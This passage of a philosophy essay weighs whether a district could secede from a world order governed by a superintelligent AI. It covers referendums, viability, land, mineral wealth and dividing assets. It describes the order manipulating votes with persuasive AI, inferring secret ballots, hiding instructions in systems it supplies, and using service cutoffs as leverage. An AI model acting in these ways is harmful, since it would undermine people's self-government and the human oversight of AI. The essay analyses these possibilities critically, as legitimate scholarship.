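If the order campaigned hard and residents still voted three to one to leave, they almost certainly wanted to leave. A three-to-one vote to stay would not establish that they wanted to stay, because the order is the better persuader. The order could also influence the result without campaigning. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the suppliers of persuasive AI could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their systems will argue for, and the order might supply every system in the district.

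Secessionist leaders also have reasons to manipulate people, especially if they expect to govern the new state. They could promise that the order would keep supplying medicine after independence, even if it hadn't agreed to. If they had a persuasive AI of their own and the order stayed silent, the 75% vote would be much less convincing. They should therefore face the same scrutiny, but not from the order, which could accuse them of manipulation whenever it expected to lose.

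The ballot would also have to be secret from the AI, which might otherwise work out how each person voted. Some of the 60,000 non-voters may have stayed at home because they feared that. If residents heard both sides, independent people checked each side's claims, and a second, secret vote several months after the first produced a similar majority, it would be hard for the order to dismiss the result as manipulation.

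## Whether people could govern themselves without advanced AI

The order could accept that most residents want to leave but still object that they couldn't run a country. Choice theorists have to take this objection seriously because they think a majority has the right to secede only if it can govern.

### What states are for

Wellman, in *A Theory of Secession*, values states for the jobs that only they can do, such as securing a just peace. To do those jobs, a state has to rule everyone in a continuous territory, including people who never agreed to it. Wellman justifies this by a duty to rescue. Morris's review of the book, also titled *A Theory of Secession*, retells his example. Antonio gives a hitchhiker, Bathsheba, a lift to the next town and refuses to take her any farther. They find that violent gangs have overrun the town, and she begs him to drive her away. He never agreed to do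 that, but he has a duty to, because she is in great danger and he can help her with little sacrifice. Similarly, Wellman thinks a state may coerce people because everyone would be in danger without one.

If a state may coerce people only because they need its protection, it has no such justification where another government could protect them adequately. The viability condition therefore requires that both resulting states be able to govern. Wellman also allows borders to change only if people remain protected during and after the change.

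When part of an ordinary state wants to secede, the dispute is often about how the rest of the country would fare. Morris points out that Canada would have very little oil without Alberta, and that Americans would feel more vulnerable to attack without Hawaii. But losing the district would hardly affect the AI-governed order, so the order's case against secession would have to be that the district can't manage without it.

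### How good a government has to be

Morris complains that Wellman doesn't say how well a state must perform its functions. There are at least three possible standards.

One is a fixed threshold of basic rights. *Secession and Political Capacity*, by Kim Angell and Robert Huseby, takes its threshold from a later book that Wellman wrote with Andrew Altman. A new state must be able to protect most of the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including security, fair trials, health care and education. Altman and Wellman want people to have "sufficient prospects for a decent life", but they leave out the right to take part in government because they don't consider democracy a human right. The district could therefore meet the threshold by replacing the AI with a competent human dictator, though its voters presumably don't want one.

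Another possible standard is the level people enjoyed before the order. The old state's record is good evidence that its people can govern themselves, although the state had 25 times the district's population. But the standard is rather arbitrary, because it would require almost nothing of people from a failed state and a great deal of people from an unusually well-run country. It would also be hard to apply a century later, when nobody would remember the earlier level.

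The strictest standard is the level the AI provides now. It would forbid nearly all exit, because no human government could match a superintelligent AI, and the standard would rise every time the AI improved. Suppose the district's police kept murders to four a year, or one per 100,000 people. That rate would be good for a country today, but the district would still fail the standard if the order had eliminated murder.

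Some theories of secession come close to this standard. In *Lincoln on Secession*, Lindsay and Wellman (2003) allow a group to secede only if it will form a state "at least as just" as the one it leaves. This test works well for their purpose of explaining why the Confederacy had no right to secede and keep slavery. Under a superintelligent AI, the test could be almost impossible to pass if justice includes protecting people from murder. But they don't require the new state to be as prosperous, and they say Southerners were entitled to accept a weaker economy, just as the two of them may remain professors when they could earn more as investment brokers.

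Weltman (2018), in *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession*, argues that a group has a right to secede only if its secession would make the world better from a cosmopolitan point of view. This could still allow some exits from the order, since a second sovereign might benefit people elsewhere, but a large loss of life in the district would count heavily against secession. Weltman presents colonialism and annexation as cases where his theory must accept unwelcome conclusions. The same problem affects any standard that favours the better ruler, because a sufficiently competent empire could then keep its colonies forever. The fixed threshold avoids this problem, so it seems the best of the three, though it should also require that people have some say in government.

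### Parents and grown children

Comparing states to parents shows why Wellman's view is attractive. Parents may make decisions for a child because she can't yet make them herself. They lose that authority when she grows up, even if they would still handle her money better than she does. Most countries set the age at eighteen and don't require anyone to prove she will do as well as her parents. On Wellman's view, a state similarly loses its authority over people who want to govern themselves and can do so adequately.

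But most parents raise their children to leave home. The order has no such aim, and its subjects may become less able to govern themselves the longer it governs them. The district's older residents also belonged to a self-governing country before the order absorbed it, so they are more like adults placed under guardianship than like children. This makes their claim stronger.

The comparison is too generous to the district in another way. If a young woman leaves home and can't cope, she mostly harms herself, and she can usually go back. The district's voters would also be choosing for 100,000 children and for 60,000 adults who voted to stay.

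### "Not yet ready"

Rulers have often claimed that their subjects weren't ready to govern themselves. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave Britain, France and other powers mandates to govern former German and Ottoman territories. Its Covenant described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves". In 1931, a League commission set out something close to a viability condition. Before a mandate could end, the territory had to have a settled administration, keep the peace, defend itself, cover its own costs and provide equal justice.

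Worries about whether a people is ready to govern itself aren't always excuses for denying it independence. Iraq became independent in 1932, after Britain had vouched for its readiness. Less than a year later, the Iraqi army massacred Assyrian villagers.

The United Nations replaced the mandates with trusteeships, which were supposed to lead to self-government or independence. It set a deadline in one case, giving Italy ten years to prepare Somalia for independence, which came on schedule in 1960. In December of that year, the General Assembly adopted resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions. The resolution states that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

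This clause made sense because the colonial powers controlled the schools and the civil service, so they could cause the unreadiness they complained about. When the Congo became independent in June 1960, it had fewer than thirty university graduates after more than fifty years of Belgian rule. The army mutinied within a week. The country was unprepared, but letting Belgium stay for that reason would have rewarded it for failing to train more people.

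The order is in a similar position, since it runs the schools and decides which jobs people do. It might answer that its concern is sincere and that the resolution rejects only pretexts. But the resolution also calls for immediate steps to transfer power unconditionally to colonial peoples. It also condemns attempts to break up a country's territory, which is a more serious problem for the district because the old state could rely on the resolution more easily than one of its districts could.

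### What a country of 400,000 has to do

Iceland has about 390,000 people, and Belize and the Bahamas have about 400,000 each. All three are members of the United Nations, and nobody seriously argues that they are too small to govern themselves.

| Function | How a present state manages | What the district would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Iceland has eight district courts, an appeal court and a Supreme Court of seven judges | Whether enough people can decide cases without AI |
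| Policing | Iceland has fewer than 1,000 police officers | Whether they can investigate crimes without the order's surveillance |
| Health | Iceland has one university hospital and sends heart transplant patients to Sweden | Who would treat rare and difficult cases |
| Food | The Bahamas imports about 90% of its food | What it could grow, and whether the order would sell it the rest |
| Defence | Iceland has no standing army and relies on NATO | Whether the order would leave it alone |
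| Money | Belize fixes its dollar at two to the US dollar | Whether to issue a currency or use the order's |

Small countries also rely on outsiders for some functions of government. Belize sends its final legal appeals to a regional court in Trinidad, and the Bahamas sends them to judges in London. But these countries can choose among many partners, while the district would have only the world order to turn to.

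Defence looks like the hardest function, since no army the district could raise would stop the order. Angell and Huseby argue that a group's inability to fend off a stronger power shouldn't count against it. An unjust attack violates people's right to govern themselves but doesn't remove it. Otherwise any state could cancel a group's right to secede by threatening to invade.

Angell and Huseby think health care and education are the most demanding functions, and that wealth matters more than population. They imagine Jeff Bezos turning a warehouse into a country of about a hundred people and flying in doctors and tutors. Poorer communities could pool their resources, with each specialising in part of medicine or education. They note that no state makes all its own medicines, so requiring self-sufficiency would disqualify many existing countries.

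These solutions require someone outside who is willing to sell. Angell and Huseby say that if the United States stopped other countries from trading with Bezos's warehouse, its interference couldn't count against the warehouse's right to secede. But they don't settle whether a state has to provide help itself, and under a world order there are no other countries to trade with. If the order declined to sell medicine, it might not be interfering in their sense, but it would be odd for it to then cite the shortage as proof that the district can't govern itself.

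### Skills that people stop using

Unlike Iceland, the district has relied on a superintelligent AI for twenty years. There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on much weaker systems. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

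The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 before. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. The study also didn't test whether the doctors would recover their skill after working without AI for a while.

People may also fail to learn skills in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm, so the order could probably keep people skilled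 if it chose to.

Neither study provides much evidence about what twenty years of superintelligent AI would do to judges, police officers or engineers, but age alone is a problem. A judge who was 45 when the order took over is now 65, and one who had just qualified at 25 is now 45 and may have decided very few cases. In another twenty years, hardly anyone of working age will have done these jobs without the AI. So if the order tells the district to wait because it isn't ready, the delay will probably make it less ready.

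A planned handover would be better. Human judges could decide cases first and let the AI check them afterwards, and doctors could read scans before seeing its opinion. Training a specialist doctor takes over ten years in many countries, so the handover might take that long. It should have a fixed end date, as Somalia's did, because otherwise the order would decide when its own rule ended.

### Fifteen years of life

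If losing the order's medicine cut every resident's life expectancy from 95 to 80, the district's 400,000 people would lose 6 million years of life. This total overstates the loss, because older residents have already had part of the benefit. By the same estimate, the 180,000 people who voted to leave would lose 2.7 million years, and those who didn't would lose 3.3 million, including 1.5 million lost by children.

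Adults may accept this loss for themselves. Lindsay and Wellman discuss Dax Cowart, who was blinded and badly burned in an explosion. He wanted to die, but hospital staff kept giving him agonising treatment against his wishes. Years later he was glad to be alive but still insisted that he had had a right to refuse. By the same reasoning, the district's adults could have a right to leave even if many would later regret it.

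The adults who voted to stay are in a different position. Lindsay and Wellman suggest that unwilling members of a new state could plausibly object if secession reduced them to extreme hardship, because each has a right to a decent minimum. A life expectancy of 80 is well above any reasonable minimum, since the world average today is about 73. Those who care most about the extra years could move back to the order's territory, but they would have to give up their homes.

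The district has to provide for its children, who can't consent to losing health care, and its adults can't waive it on their behalf. Angell and Huseby's purest example of a tiny state involves no children. It is a hermit who is already educated and chooses to go without health care. They say such a state could last indefinitely by admitting more adults like her.

How much the children would lose depends on whether they could return. Most of the difference between a life expectancy of 80 and one of 95 comes from surviving longer in old age, so someone who moved back at eighteen could recover most of those years. Being able to return at eighteen would not help children who died before then. With 100,000 children, the district probably has about 5,600 births a year. In countries where life expectancy is now around 80, between 2 and 7 of every 1,000 children die before they are five. At those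 rates, 11 to 39 young children would die in the district each year, and the order could presumably prevent many of those deaths.

So the district should guarantee that young adults can leave, and should ask the order to admit seriously ill children for treatment. Angell and Huseby describe a similar possibility for Baarle, a village divided between Belgian and Dutch enclaves, whose residents could cross the border for schools and doctors. Treating a few thousand sick children a year would cost the order almost nothing. If it refused, it would bear much of the blame for the deaths of children it could have saved.

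### Buying AI from the order

The district could also buy the order's drugs and some of its AI services, and perhaps recover much of the fifteen years. It would then depend on a supplier that had not wanted it to leave. Panama has used the US dollar for over a century. In 1988 the United States cut off Panama's supply of dollars to pressure Manuel Noriega, the country's military ruler. Panama's banks closed for about two months and its economy shrank by more than 10%. Noriega stayed in power until American troops invaded the following year.

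Panama remained independent, although its dependence on a supplier had given the United States a great deal of leverage. The district's independence would be nominal if the order could reverse any of its decisions by threatening to stop a service. Whether such a threat would work depends on how long the district could manage without the service. It could store two years' supply of most drugs, which would give it time to negotiate or find substitutes. But if the order's AI ran the power grid, a threat to switch it off would work within hours.

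Some services would compromise the district's independence even without a threat. An AI that advised every judge, directed the police or counted the votes could influence the government in ways nobody noticed. The district should keep the order's AI out of these jobs, even if people would do them worse. It could more safely use AI to design drugs or forecast the weather, because people can check the results.

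If the district ran AI on its own computers, the order couldn't cut off its access. But the order might have hidden instructions in any system it had built, and nobody in the district could find them. Systems that people built before the order took over would be safer, though much less capable. The order might object to these as well if the district could develop them into something dangerous.

A contract could help by fixing prices and requiring, say, five years' notice before the order ended a service. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no authority can enforce terms between states the way courts enforce the terms of a divorce. The district would therefore need to keep its own stocks and continue training people to work without the AI, even while the order supplied everything it had promised.

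## Which land and resources a departing group could claim

A group can be willing and able to govern itself and still have no right to the land where it wants to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer stressed in 1991 that secessionists take part of the territory an existing state claims, besides forming a new association or ceasing to obey the law. *Secession and the Two Types of Territorial Claims* (Brilmayer 2015) describes the conventional approach, which is to judge whether the secessionists are a "people" sufficiently distinct from everyone else in the state. But 300,000 adults opposed to AI rule and scattered across the world's cities could be a very distinct people and still have no territory to leave with.

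The district's residents at least live in one place. Their vote shows that most of them want to govern it, but they also need an argument that they have a right to do so.

### Five accounts of who has a right to land

Locke builds a state's territory out of private property, which people gain by working on land or acquiring it from others. Once they place land under a commonwealth, they can't withdraw it while the commonwealth lasts. But Locke says foreign conquest is the usual way a commonwealth ends, and that its members are then free to provide for their own safety in some other society. If the order's takeover dissolved the old state, the district's landowners don't have to restore it before founding a new one. This result is better for them than what most theories give, because it avoids the objection that their claim belongs to all 10 million people the order annexed.

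The disadvantage of Locke's account is that departing landowners could take only their own land with them. Landowners who voted to stay could keep theirs under the order, so the new state's territory might be broken up by plots that the order still governed. Tenants would bring no land. If the order had bought most of the housing over twenty years, its opponents might own very little of the district.

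Cara Nine avoids the holes by applying Locke's reasoning about individual property to groups. In *Global Justice and Territory* (2012), she argues that a group can collectively gain jurisdiction over land by establishing just institutions there. In the district, the old state's whole population did this, so her account favours the 10 million. The order could say that it has since run better institutions on the same land, but that wouldn't give it a right to land it took wrongfully, just as repairing a stolen house doesn't make someone its owner.

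Nine also argues that a people that loses its territory, for example because its islands disappear under the sea, may have a claim to some of another state's. Her reason is that territorial rights are subject to a version of Locke's condition that anyone who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. An order that governs the whole Earth leaves no land for anyone else to govern. By extension, Nine's condition might entitle people who reject its rule to a territory somewhere, even if they had no special claim to the district.

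The order could then offer them land elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical international body that gives a permanent minority either the land it occupies or other land, and notes that after the Second World War some people proposed putting a Jewish state in part of Germany. A decent empty region would suit secessionists who care only about self-government, but not those who want to govern the place where they have homes, jobs and family graves.

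Anna Stilz's theory explains why that matters. She thinks people have occupancy rights, or rights to keep living in a place, because their way of life depends on being there. A state has a right to rule a territory only if its population has occupancy rights there, it provides basic justice, and it reflects the population's shared will. The district's residents have occupancy rights, and a competent government could provide basic justice. But most of them no longer share the political will that the order's right to rule would depend on. Stilz expects autonomy to be enough for most dissatisfied minorities, but a choice theorist could use her conditions to argue that the district has a better claim to the land than the order.

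The encyclopedia warns that occupancy rights can also help the opponents of a secession. If a state lets its citizens move freely, people usually think they have occupancy rights throughout its territory. Under a world order with free movement, all 8 billion people might therefore have occupancy rights in the district. The encyclopedia replies that residents have weightier rights if living there is important to their projects. That seems correct, because a family that has farmed a hillside for a century would lose more by leaving than a stranger would by being kept out. But the comparison mainly shows who should be able to live there, not who should govern, since residents could keep their farms under the order's jurisdiction.

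Margaret Moore argues that land belongs to the political peoples that justly occupy it, so the residents' claim depends partly on whether they have a political identity and a history of governing together that are separate from the old state's. If they lack that history now, they could gain it through autonomy, for example by running their own schools, courts and clinics for thirty years.

Avery Kolers argues that a group's connection to its land comes from what the group does there. The group has a stronger claim if it has used the land in a distinctive way over time and particular features of the land are part of its identity. This could help set a sensible border, since a river or grazing area might matter more to residents than the line an administrator drew. But the order may have unintentionally weakened such connections. If its machines have run the farms for twenty years, many younger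 residents may never have worked on the land. Borrowing from Kolers would also create a problem for choice theorists. According to the encyclopedia, if the right to secede depends on a group's attachment to a place, it no longer depends only on what people choose.

These accounts support the residents' claim to inhabited places better than their claim to the metal. Occupancy and attachment give them little claim to metal under an empty desert that nobody visited until surveyors found it there. If the metal were under the valley that voted to stay, drawing the new border to include the valley would not help much. Harry Beran's rule lets a smaller area vote to rejoin the old state, so the valley's residents could do that and take the metal with them.

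### Land taken by disarming its owner

The order's own claim to the land began with a threat. Locke compares an unjust conqueror to a robber who breaks into a house and forces the owner, with a dagger at his throat, to sign it away, and argues that neither gains title. Similarly, under the 1969 convention on the law of treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by an unlawful threat of force. So even if the old state's president signed an instrument of surrender, this wouldn't make the takeover lawful.

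*Secession and Annexation*, an article prompted by Russia's seizure of Crimea, bases territorial claims on self-determination and argues that the reasons for condemning annexation also support secession. If the AI-governed order wronged residents by making them its subjects without asking them, refusing to let them secede seems to continue that wrong.

Wellman's explanation, that even a takeover that exploits nobody denies people self-determination, is the one that remains for why the order was wrong to annex the old state. The wrong in many other annexations can be explained mainly by the wars they start and the borders they unsettle, which is also a reason to oppose secession. But the order took the old state without a war and then abolished the only borders that another war could have unsettled.

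Good government since then would strengthen the order's title on some accounts. On Stilz's account, it would show that the order provides basic justice, but not that its rule reflects the residents' shared will. If the other 9.6 million people are content, the order could have a good title to the rest of the old state but not to the district.

The order could find a better argument in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), where the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that changed circumstances can make a holding just even though it began with a theft. In his example, one group wrongly takes over another's waterhole, and then a drought leaves too few waterholes for everyone. The thieves may now have a right to keep using it, because the drought would have entitled them to share it even if they had never taken it.

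Suppose that in the district the order has built a computing centre that runs hospitals for 50 million people elsewhere. Those patients have done nothing wrong, and Waldron's argument gives the order a good reason to keep the centre running, but not to keep control of the schools or the police. Kazakhstan inherited the Soviet Union's main launch site, Baikonur, in 1991, and Russia has rented it for most of the time since. The order could likewise lease the computing centre until it had built a replacement.

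People who moved to the district after the takeover also need protection. They didn't disarm anyone, and after twenty years many will have children there. When Estonia and Latvia regained independence, they refused automatic citizenship to most people who had settled there under Soviet rule, leaving hundreds of thousands stateless. The district could avoid this by giving every current resident citizenship. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether opponents of a secession should also be able to keep their old citizenship, and whether they deserve compensation if new property laws cost them money. Neither would be a large burden in a district of 400,000.

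### Who gets the value of the metal

Even if the district gets the land, it may not be entitled to all the money from the minerals under it. Jurisdiction over a mine is the power to license, inspect or close it. Someone else can own the minerals, as the farmer on the surface often does in the United States. The income can go to a third party through taxes. Norway, for instance, taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, while the companies run the platforms. The encyclopedia similarly treats control over resources as something a theory of territory has to justify in addition to jurisdiction.

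International practice mostly gives a territory's resources to the state or people there. In 1962, the UN General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. Many former colonies supported this because foreign companies controlled their mines and oilfields. On this view, a departing district would keep its land and all the resources on it.

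Suppose the world's reserves of the metal yield $800 billion a year after mining costs, or $100 for each of 8 billion people. If the district has 5% of the reserves, its metal yields $40 billion a year, or $100,000 for each resident.

Hillel Steiner thinks natural resources belong equally to everyone because nobody made them. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he proposes a global fund into which owners pay the full value of the natural resources they hold, minus any value that human work has added. The fund pays everyone an equal share. The district would pay in $40 billion a year and get back $40 million.

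Charles Beitz proposes a less strict principle in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He imagines representatives of all societies agreeing on principles without knowing which resources their own society has. He argues that they would choose to redistribute resources in case their own society had few, so that resource-poor societies could still support just institutions and protect human rights. This principle might require little from the district if the order's subjects were already rich.

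Equal shares should apply to all natural resources together, including farmland, water and oil, so the thousandfold difference in one metal may overstate how far the district exceeds its share. If the metal made up 0.1% of the total value of all natural resources and the district had no others, the district would hold 0.005% of the total, exactly its share by population. If the metal made up 2%, the district would hold at least twenty times its share.

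Another problem with Steiner's fund is that it would charge people for resources they want to leave in the ground. If the residents considered the mountain above the ore sacred, they would still owe $40 billion a year for metal they never sold, and would have to mine the mountain to pay. Charging them only for what they dig up would reduce the fund's income, but it would be fairer, because a community should be able to value a mountain for something other than its price.

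The order could also offer very little for the metal, because it would be an independent district's only foreign customer. The residents could not hold out indefinitely for more. Goldstein and Salib point out that an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes and may lose everything, and a superintelligent AI would probably find a substitute faster than a human industry would. Any fund would therefore need an independent estimate of the metal's value. Otherwise, the district might owe a share of $40 billion on metal it had sold for $1 billion.

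These arguments don't give the order a reason to refuse secession. If everyone has an equal claim to the metal, the district owes most of the metal's value to others whether or not it secedes. The order would also owe the residents their equal share of every mine and oilfield elsewhere.

Thomas Nagel argues in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) that strong duties of economic equality hold only among people who live under the same sovereign. Today, this means a rich country owes much less to foreigners than to its own citizens. Under a world order, everyone would share a sovereign, so even Nagel's view would seem to require equality across the whole world. A rich district could then reduce what it owed by leaving, which would give it a selfish reason to secede. This makes it more important whether the district's duties are assessed before or after it leaves.

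According to the encyclopedia, critics of choice theories object that Christopher Wellman's theory would let well-off regions abandon poorer ones. Their example is Catalonia, whose secession could leave Spain with too little money for its welfare state. Wellman first replied that secessionists can't take commodities the remaining state needs to function. This limit would rarely protect more than the basic functions of government, which an order left with 95% of the metal could surely still perform. Wellman later added that what a rich region owes is a separate question from whether it may leave.

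That separation seems right, and it suggests a reasonable settlement. The district would govern its mines, including whether to open them, and pay most of its income from metal sales into a common fund. A group that wanted to leave mainly for the money would then gain little.

### Divorce when the poorer party leaves

Wellman explains his later reply with the divorce analogy. Wealthy people are allowed to divorce poorer spouses, and nobody thinks the difference in wealth should prevent it. The difference does affect the terms of the divorce, and the richer spouse usually has to provide more support than the other needs to survive. The encyclopedia's objection is that once a rich region is independent, it has little reason to keep paying and no court can make it.

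In the district's case, the order is richer than the group leaving it. The district has more metal per person, but the order has the AI, nearly all the machines and most of the knowledge gained in the past twenty years. The encyclopedia's objection therefore protects the wrong party here, because the order could enforce any debt by seizing the mines in an afternoon, while the district would have no way to collect from the order.

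If the analogy works in both directions, the order should owe the district some support. The order's defenders could reply that the residents chose to leave. Wellman and Peter Lindsay say that secessionists may accept a weaker economy in exchange for independence, which suggests that they should bear that loss themselves and not expect the order to make up for it.

But divorce courts also consider how a spouse became dependent. If a woman gave up her career because the couple agreed that her husband would earn the money, a court may require him to support her while she retrains. The world order should likewise pay for the district's transition, because it has run the hospitals, power grid and schools there for two decades, and residents who could have become surgeons or engineers had little reason to. Ten or fifteen years of medicine, equipment and training would allow enough time to train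 specialist doctors, and the payments could fall as local people took over.

Permanent support up to the order's standard of living would be harder to justify. The old state never had a life expectancy of 95, so the order didn't take that away from anyone. Helping the residents live that long after they left would be generous, but the divorce analogy doesn't require it. Payments for an equal share of the world's natural resources, however, would continue indefinitely, because the residents would be receiving what was already theirs.

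The residents never agreed to join the order, so annulment would be a closer comparison than divorce. The order still couldn't avoid paying for that reason, because an English court that annuls a marriage can divide the couple's property and order one of them to support the other.

### Dividing machines, knowledge and debts

States that break up have had to divide property such as embassies and fighter jets. The most detailed rules for this are in the 1983 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of State Property, Archives and Debts. It has never come into force, because it needs fifteen parties and only about half that number have joined. It also covers only successions that comply with international law, so an unlawful secession would fall outside it. Its rules are still a useful starting point where the two sides haven't agreed on something else.

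| What the states divide | Rule when part of a state separates | What the district might get |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state property in the territory | Goes to the new state | Roads, schools, hospitals and any ore the order owns |
| Movable state property connected with running the territory | Goes to the new state | Hospital equipment and police vehicles |
| Other movable state property | The new state gets an equitable share | Some of the order's machines and computer chips |
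| Archives needed to administer the territory | Go to the new state | Land, court and medical records |
| State debt, meaning debt to other states, international organisations and the like | The new state takes an equitable share | Probably nothing, since a world order would have no other states to owe |

The convention has separate rules for former dependent territories, which were mostly colonies. They take on none of the old ruler's debt unless they agree to, and they get a share of movable property in proportion to what they contributed to creating it. The district would prefer these rules. Whether it qualifies would depend on whether its position in the order is more like a colony's or an ordinary province's, and that question is a large part of the dispute between the two sides.

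Czechoslovakia shows what an equitable share can mean. When it split in 1993, each republic kept the fixed federal property on its own territory. They divided most of the rest two to one in favor of the Czech Republic, because there were about twice as many Czechs as Slovaks. The split was peaceful and both governments wanted it, but they still argued for years about gold and a disputed debt between their central banks.

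By the same rule, the district would get one twenty-thousandth of the order's movable property. If the order owned 2 billion advanced chips, the district would get 100,000 of them. Dividing the chips by contribution could give it more. If the district had supplied 5% of the metal in the chips, and the metal accounted for 2% of their cost, it would have contributed 0.1% of the total cost and would get 2 million chips.

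The residents can't easily make that second claim while accepting Steiner's view of resources. If the metal belonged equally to everyone, the district contributed only the work of mining it, and the order's machines may have done that. A claim based on population is simpler and doesn't depend on who owned the metal. Either way, the order might refuse to hand over the chips because they could be dangerous, which is a separate objection the residents would need to answer.

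The order could also easily avoid these rules. The convention covers only property that the state owns under its own law, so the order could transfer its chips to a company or declare that the AI owned them. It could also avoid building anything valuable in places that might leave. An agreement would therefore have to list the assets by what they do and count them as of a fixed date, preferably one before the referendum.

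Knowledge is easier to share than machines. Goldstein and Salib note that everyone can use a scientific discovery without leaving less of it for others. The order could give the district a copy of its medical research and still have all of it. Governments usually let inventors charge for their discoveries because inventors might not do the work otherwise, but an AI that does research anyway doesn't need that incentive. The order also learned much of what it knows from books and data that people produced, including people in the old state. There seems to be no good reason to withhold this knowledge, except for information that would help someone build a weapon.

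The Soviet Union's breakup provides a closer precedent for annexed people. In December 1991, several of the republics agreed to divide its foreign debts and assets by percentages, with about 61% going to Russia and 16% to Ukraine. The scheme soon proved unworkable, partly because creditors doubted that the poorer republics would pay. Russia then offered to take on the other republics' shares of the debt in exchange for their shares of the foreign assets, an arrangement known as the "zero option", and most accepted. The Baltic states refused any part of the debt from the beginning, arguing that the Soviet Union had occupied them and that they weren't its successors.

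The convention's debt rule doesn't cover what the order owes its own people, such as pensions, so the two sides would have to negotiate who pays. The district could take the Baltic position and refuse any share of these obligations because it never agreed to join, but it would then be awkward to demand a share of everything the order had built elsewhere. Under a zero option, the district would keep whatever is on its territory, take on no debts and give up any claim to the rest. This would be quick and simple, but it would leave the district with little, because nearly all the order's wealth consists of AI and machines located elsewhere. The residents would do better to claim compensation for the takeover and ask for it in chips and medical equipment.

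### A share of space

Resources on Earth may be a small part of what the district gives up. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that almost all the resources anyone can ever use are outside the solar system. Even within the solar system, the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. An equal share per person would give the district's 400,000 people 50,000 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

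No state can currently own territory in space, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes outer space and celestial bodies "not subject to national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or in any other way. The treaty is less clear about whether a company can mine an asteroid and sell what it extracts. The United States has allowed its citizens to own such material since 2015, and Forethought describes the American position as very permissive.

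MacAskill thinks it "reasonably likely" that countries or companies will end up with a rule of "seizers keepers", in which whoever grabs resources in space first keeps them indefinitely. He thinks this is very unlikely to be the best way to allocate them and could waste almost all the value the future might have had. He asks whether everyone should get an equal share instead, and whether future generations and digital people should count, but doesn't claim to know. A summary of the essay, *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, suggests promoting an interpretation of the treaty under which such grabs are clearly illegal.

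Goldstein and Salib are less worried about who arrives first because, they argue, trade moves resources to whoever can use them best. Rockefeller and Carnegie began with enormous advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Governments can also break up a company that becomes too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib think common ownership would weaken people's incentives to use resources, and that dividing everything equally would create too many small owners who could each hold up a project. They prefer medium-sized private holdings, even if the first to arrive gets them.

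This is a reasonable answer in a world with many companies and a government above them. But a world order could be the owner, the main inventor and the government, in which case nobody could break it up. It might trade with the district if the district had something useful to offer. Goldstein and Salib say that civilisations with very different abilities can both gain from trade, but that doesn't determine how much the weaker one would get. People who start with no holdings have to rely on selling their work or on redistribution, and a district that has left may not be able to rely on either.

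Their objection to equal division is also weaker against a fund like Steiner's. The order could keep large holdings and use them efficiently while giving everyone an equal share of the value, so nobody would have to negotiate with 8 billion people who each owned a tiny piece of Jupiter.

On that approach, the district's residents would keep their share when they left, because it never depended on the order's government. The result is different if claims rest on occupancy or attachment to a place. Nobody lives around other stars, so the residents can't claim them by occupancy, and neither can the order until it settles them. If it settled them all, Locke's condition that a claimant leave enough for others would count against it. The order would deserve the value its probes and factories had added, but it couldn't fairly claim to have produced the starlight.

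The treaty wouldn't be much protection in the meantime. It is an agreement among states, and if the order had absorbed all of them, no other party would be left to hold it to the terms. An independent district could sign, since the treaty is open to any state. But signing would help only if the order still accepted the treaty as binding, and any party can withdraw with a year's notice.

The order might offer independence in exchange for the district's share of space. Many residents would probably accept, since a claim to distant stars has no obvious use to people who want to run a local school. But they shouldn't be able to give it up for all their descendants, because the division this generation agrees to might last for millions of years. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after perhaps twenty years unless people reauthorise them, and he includes the use of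 space resources among the matters people don't yet know enough to settle. The district could follow that advice by accepting a small annual payment for now and requiring both sides to renegotiate every twenty years.

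## Whether there is a duty to stay in a just order

Suppose the district's residents could govern themselves adequately and had agreed on fair terms for the land and the metal. They might still owe it to other people to stay. A passer-by has a duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond even if he never promised to, and some philosophers think people have a similar duty to support just institutions. If so, the residents aren't free to leave just because they never consented.

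### Rawls's duty and Kant's reason for it

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls calls the duty to support just institutions the natural duty of justice. He argues that people must comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and do their share in them. They must also help to establish just institutions where there are none, at least if this takes little sacrifice. The institutions need only be as just as people can reasonably expect in the circumstances.

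Kant offers a reason for such a duty. Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, quotes his claim that people who are "unavoidably side by side" must leave the state of nature, in which they have no common authority, and live together under law. Kant thinks even good-natured neighbours will disagree about who owns a field, and if each does what seems right to him, none of them is safe from the others. So people may compel those they come into conflict with to join them under a common law. Waldron adds that people should begin with their near neighbours, because they can't wait until every possible dispute on Earth can be settled at once. As they come to affect people farther away, they must extend the law to include those people.

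An AI-governed order could look like the natural end of that process. Neither Rawls nor Waldron was writing about such an order, but its defender could adapt their reasoning:

1. Everyone has a duty to comply with just institutions that apply to them.
2. The order is just.
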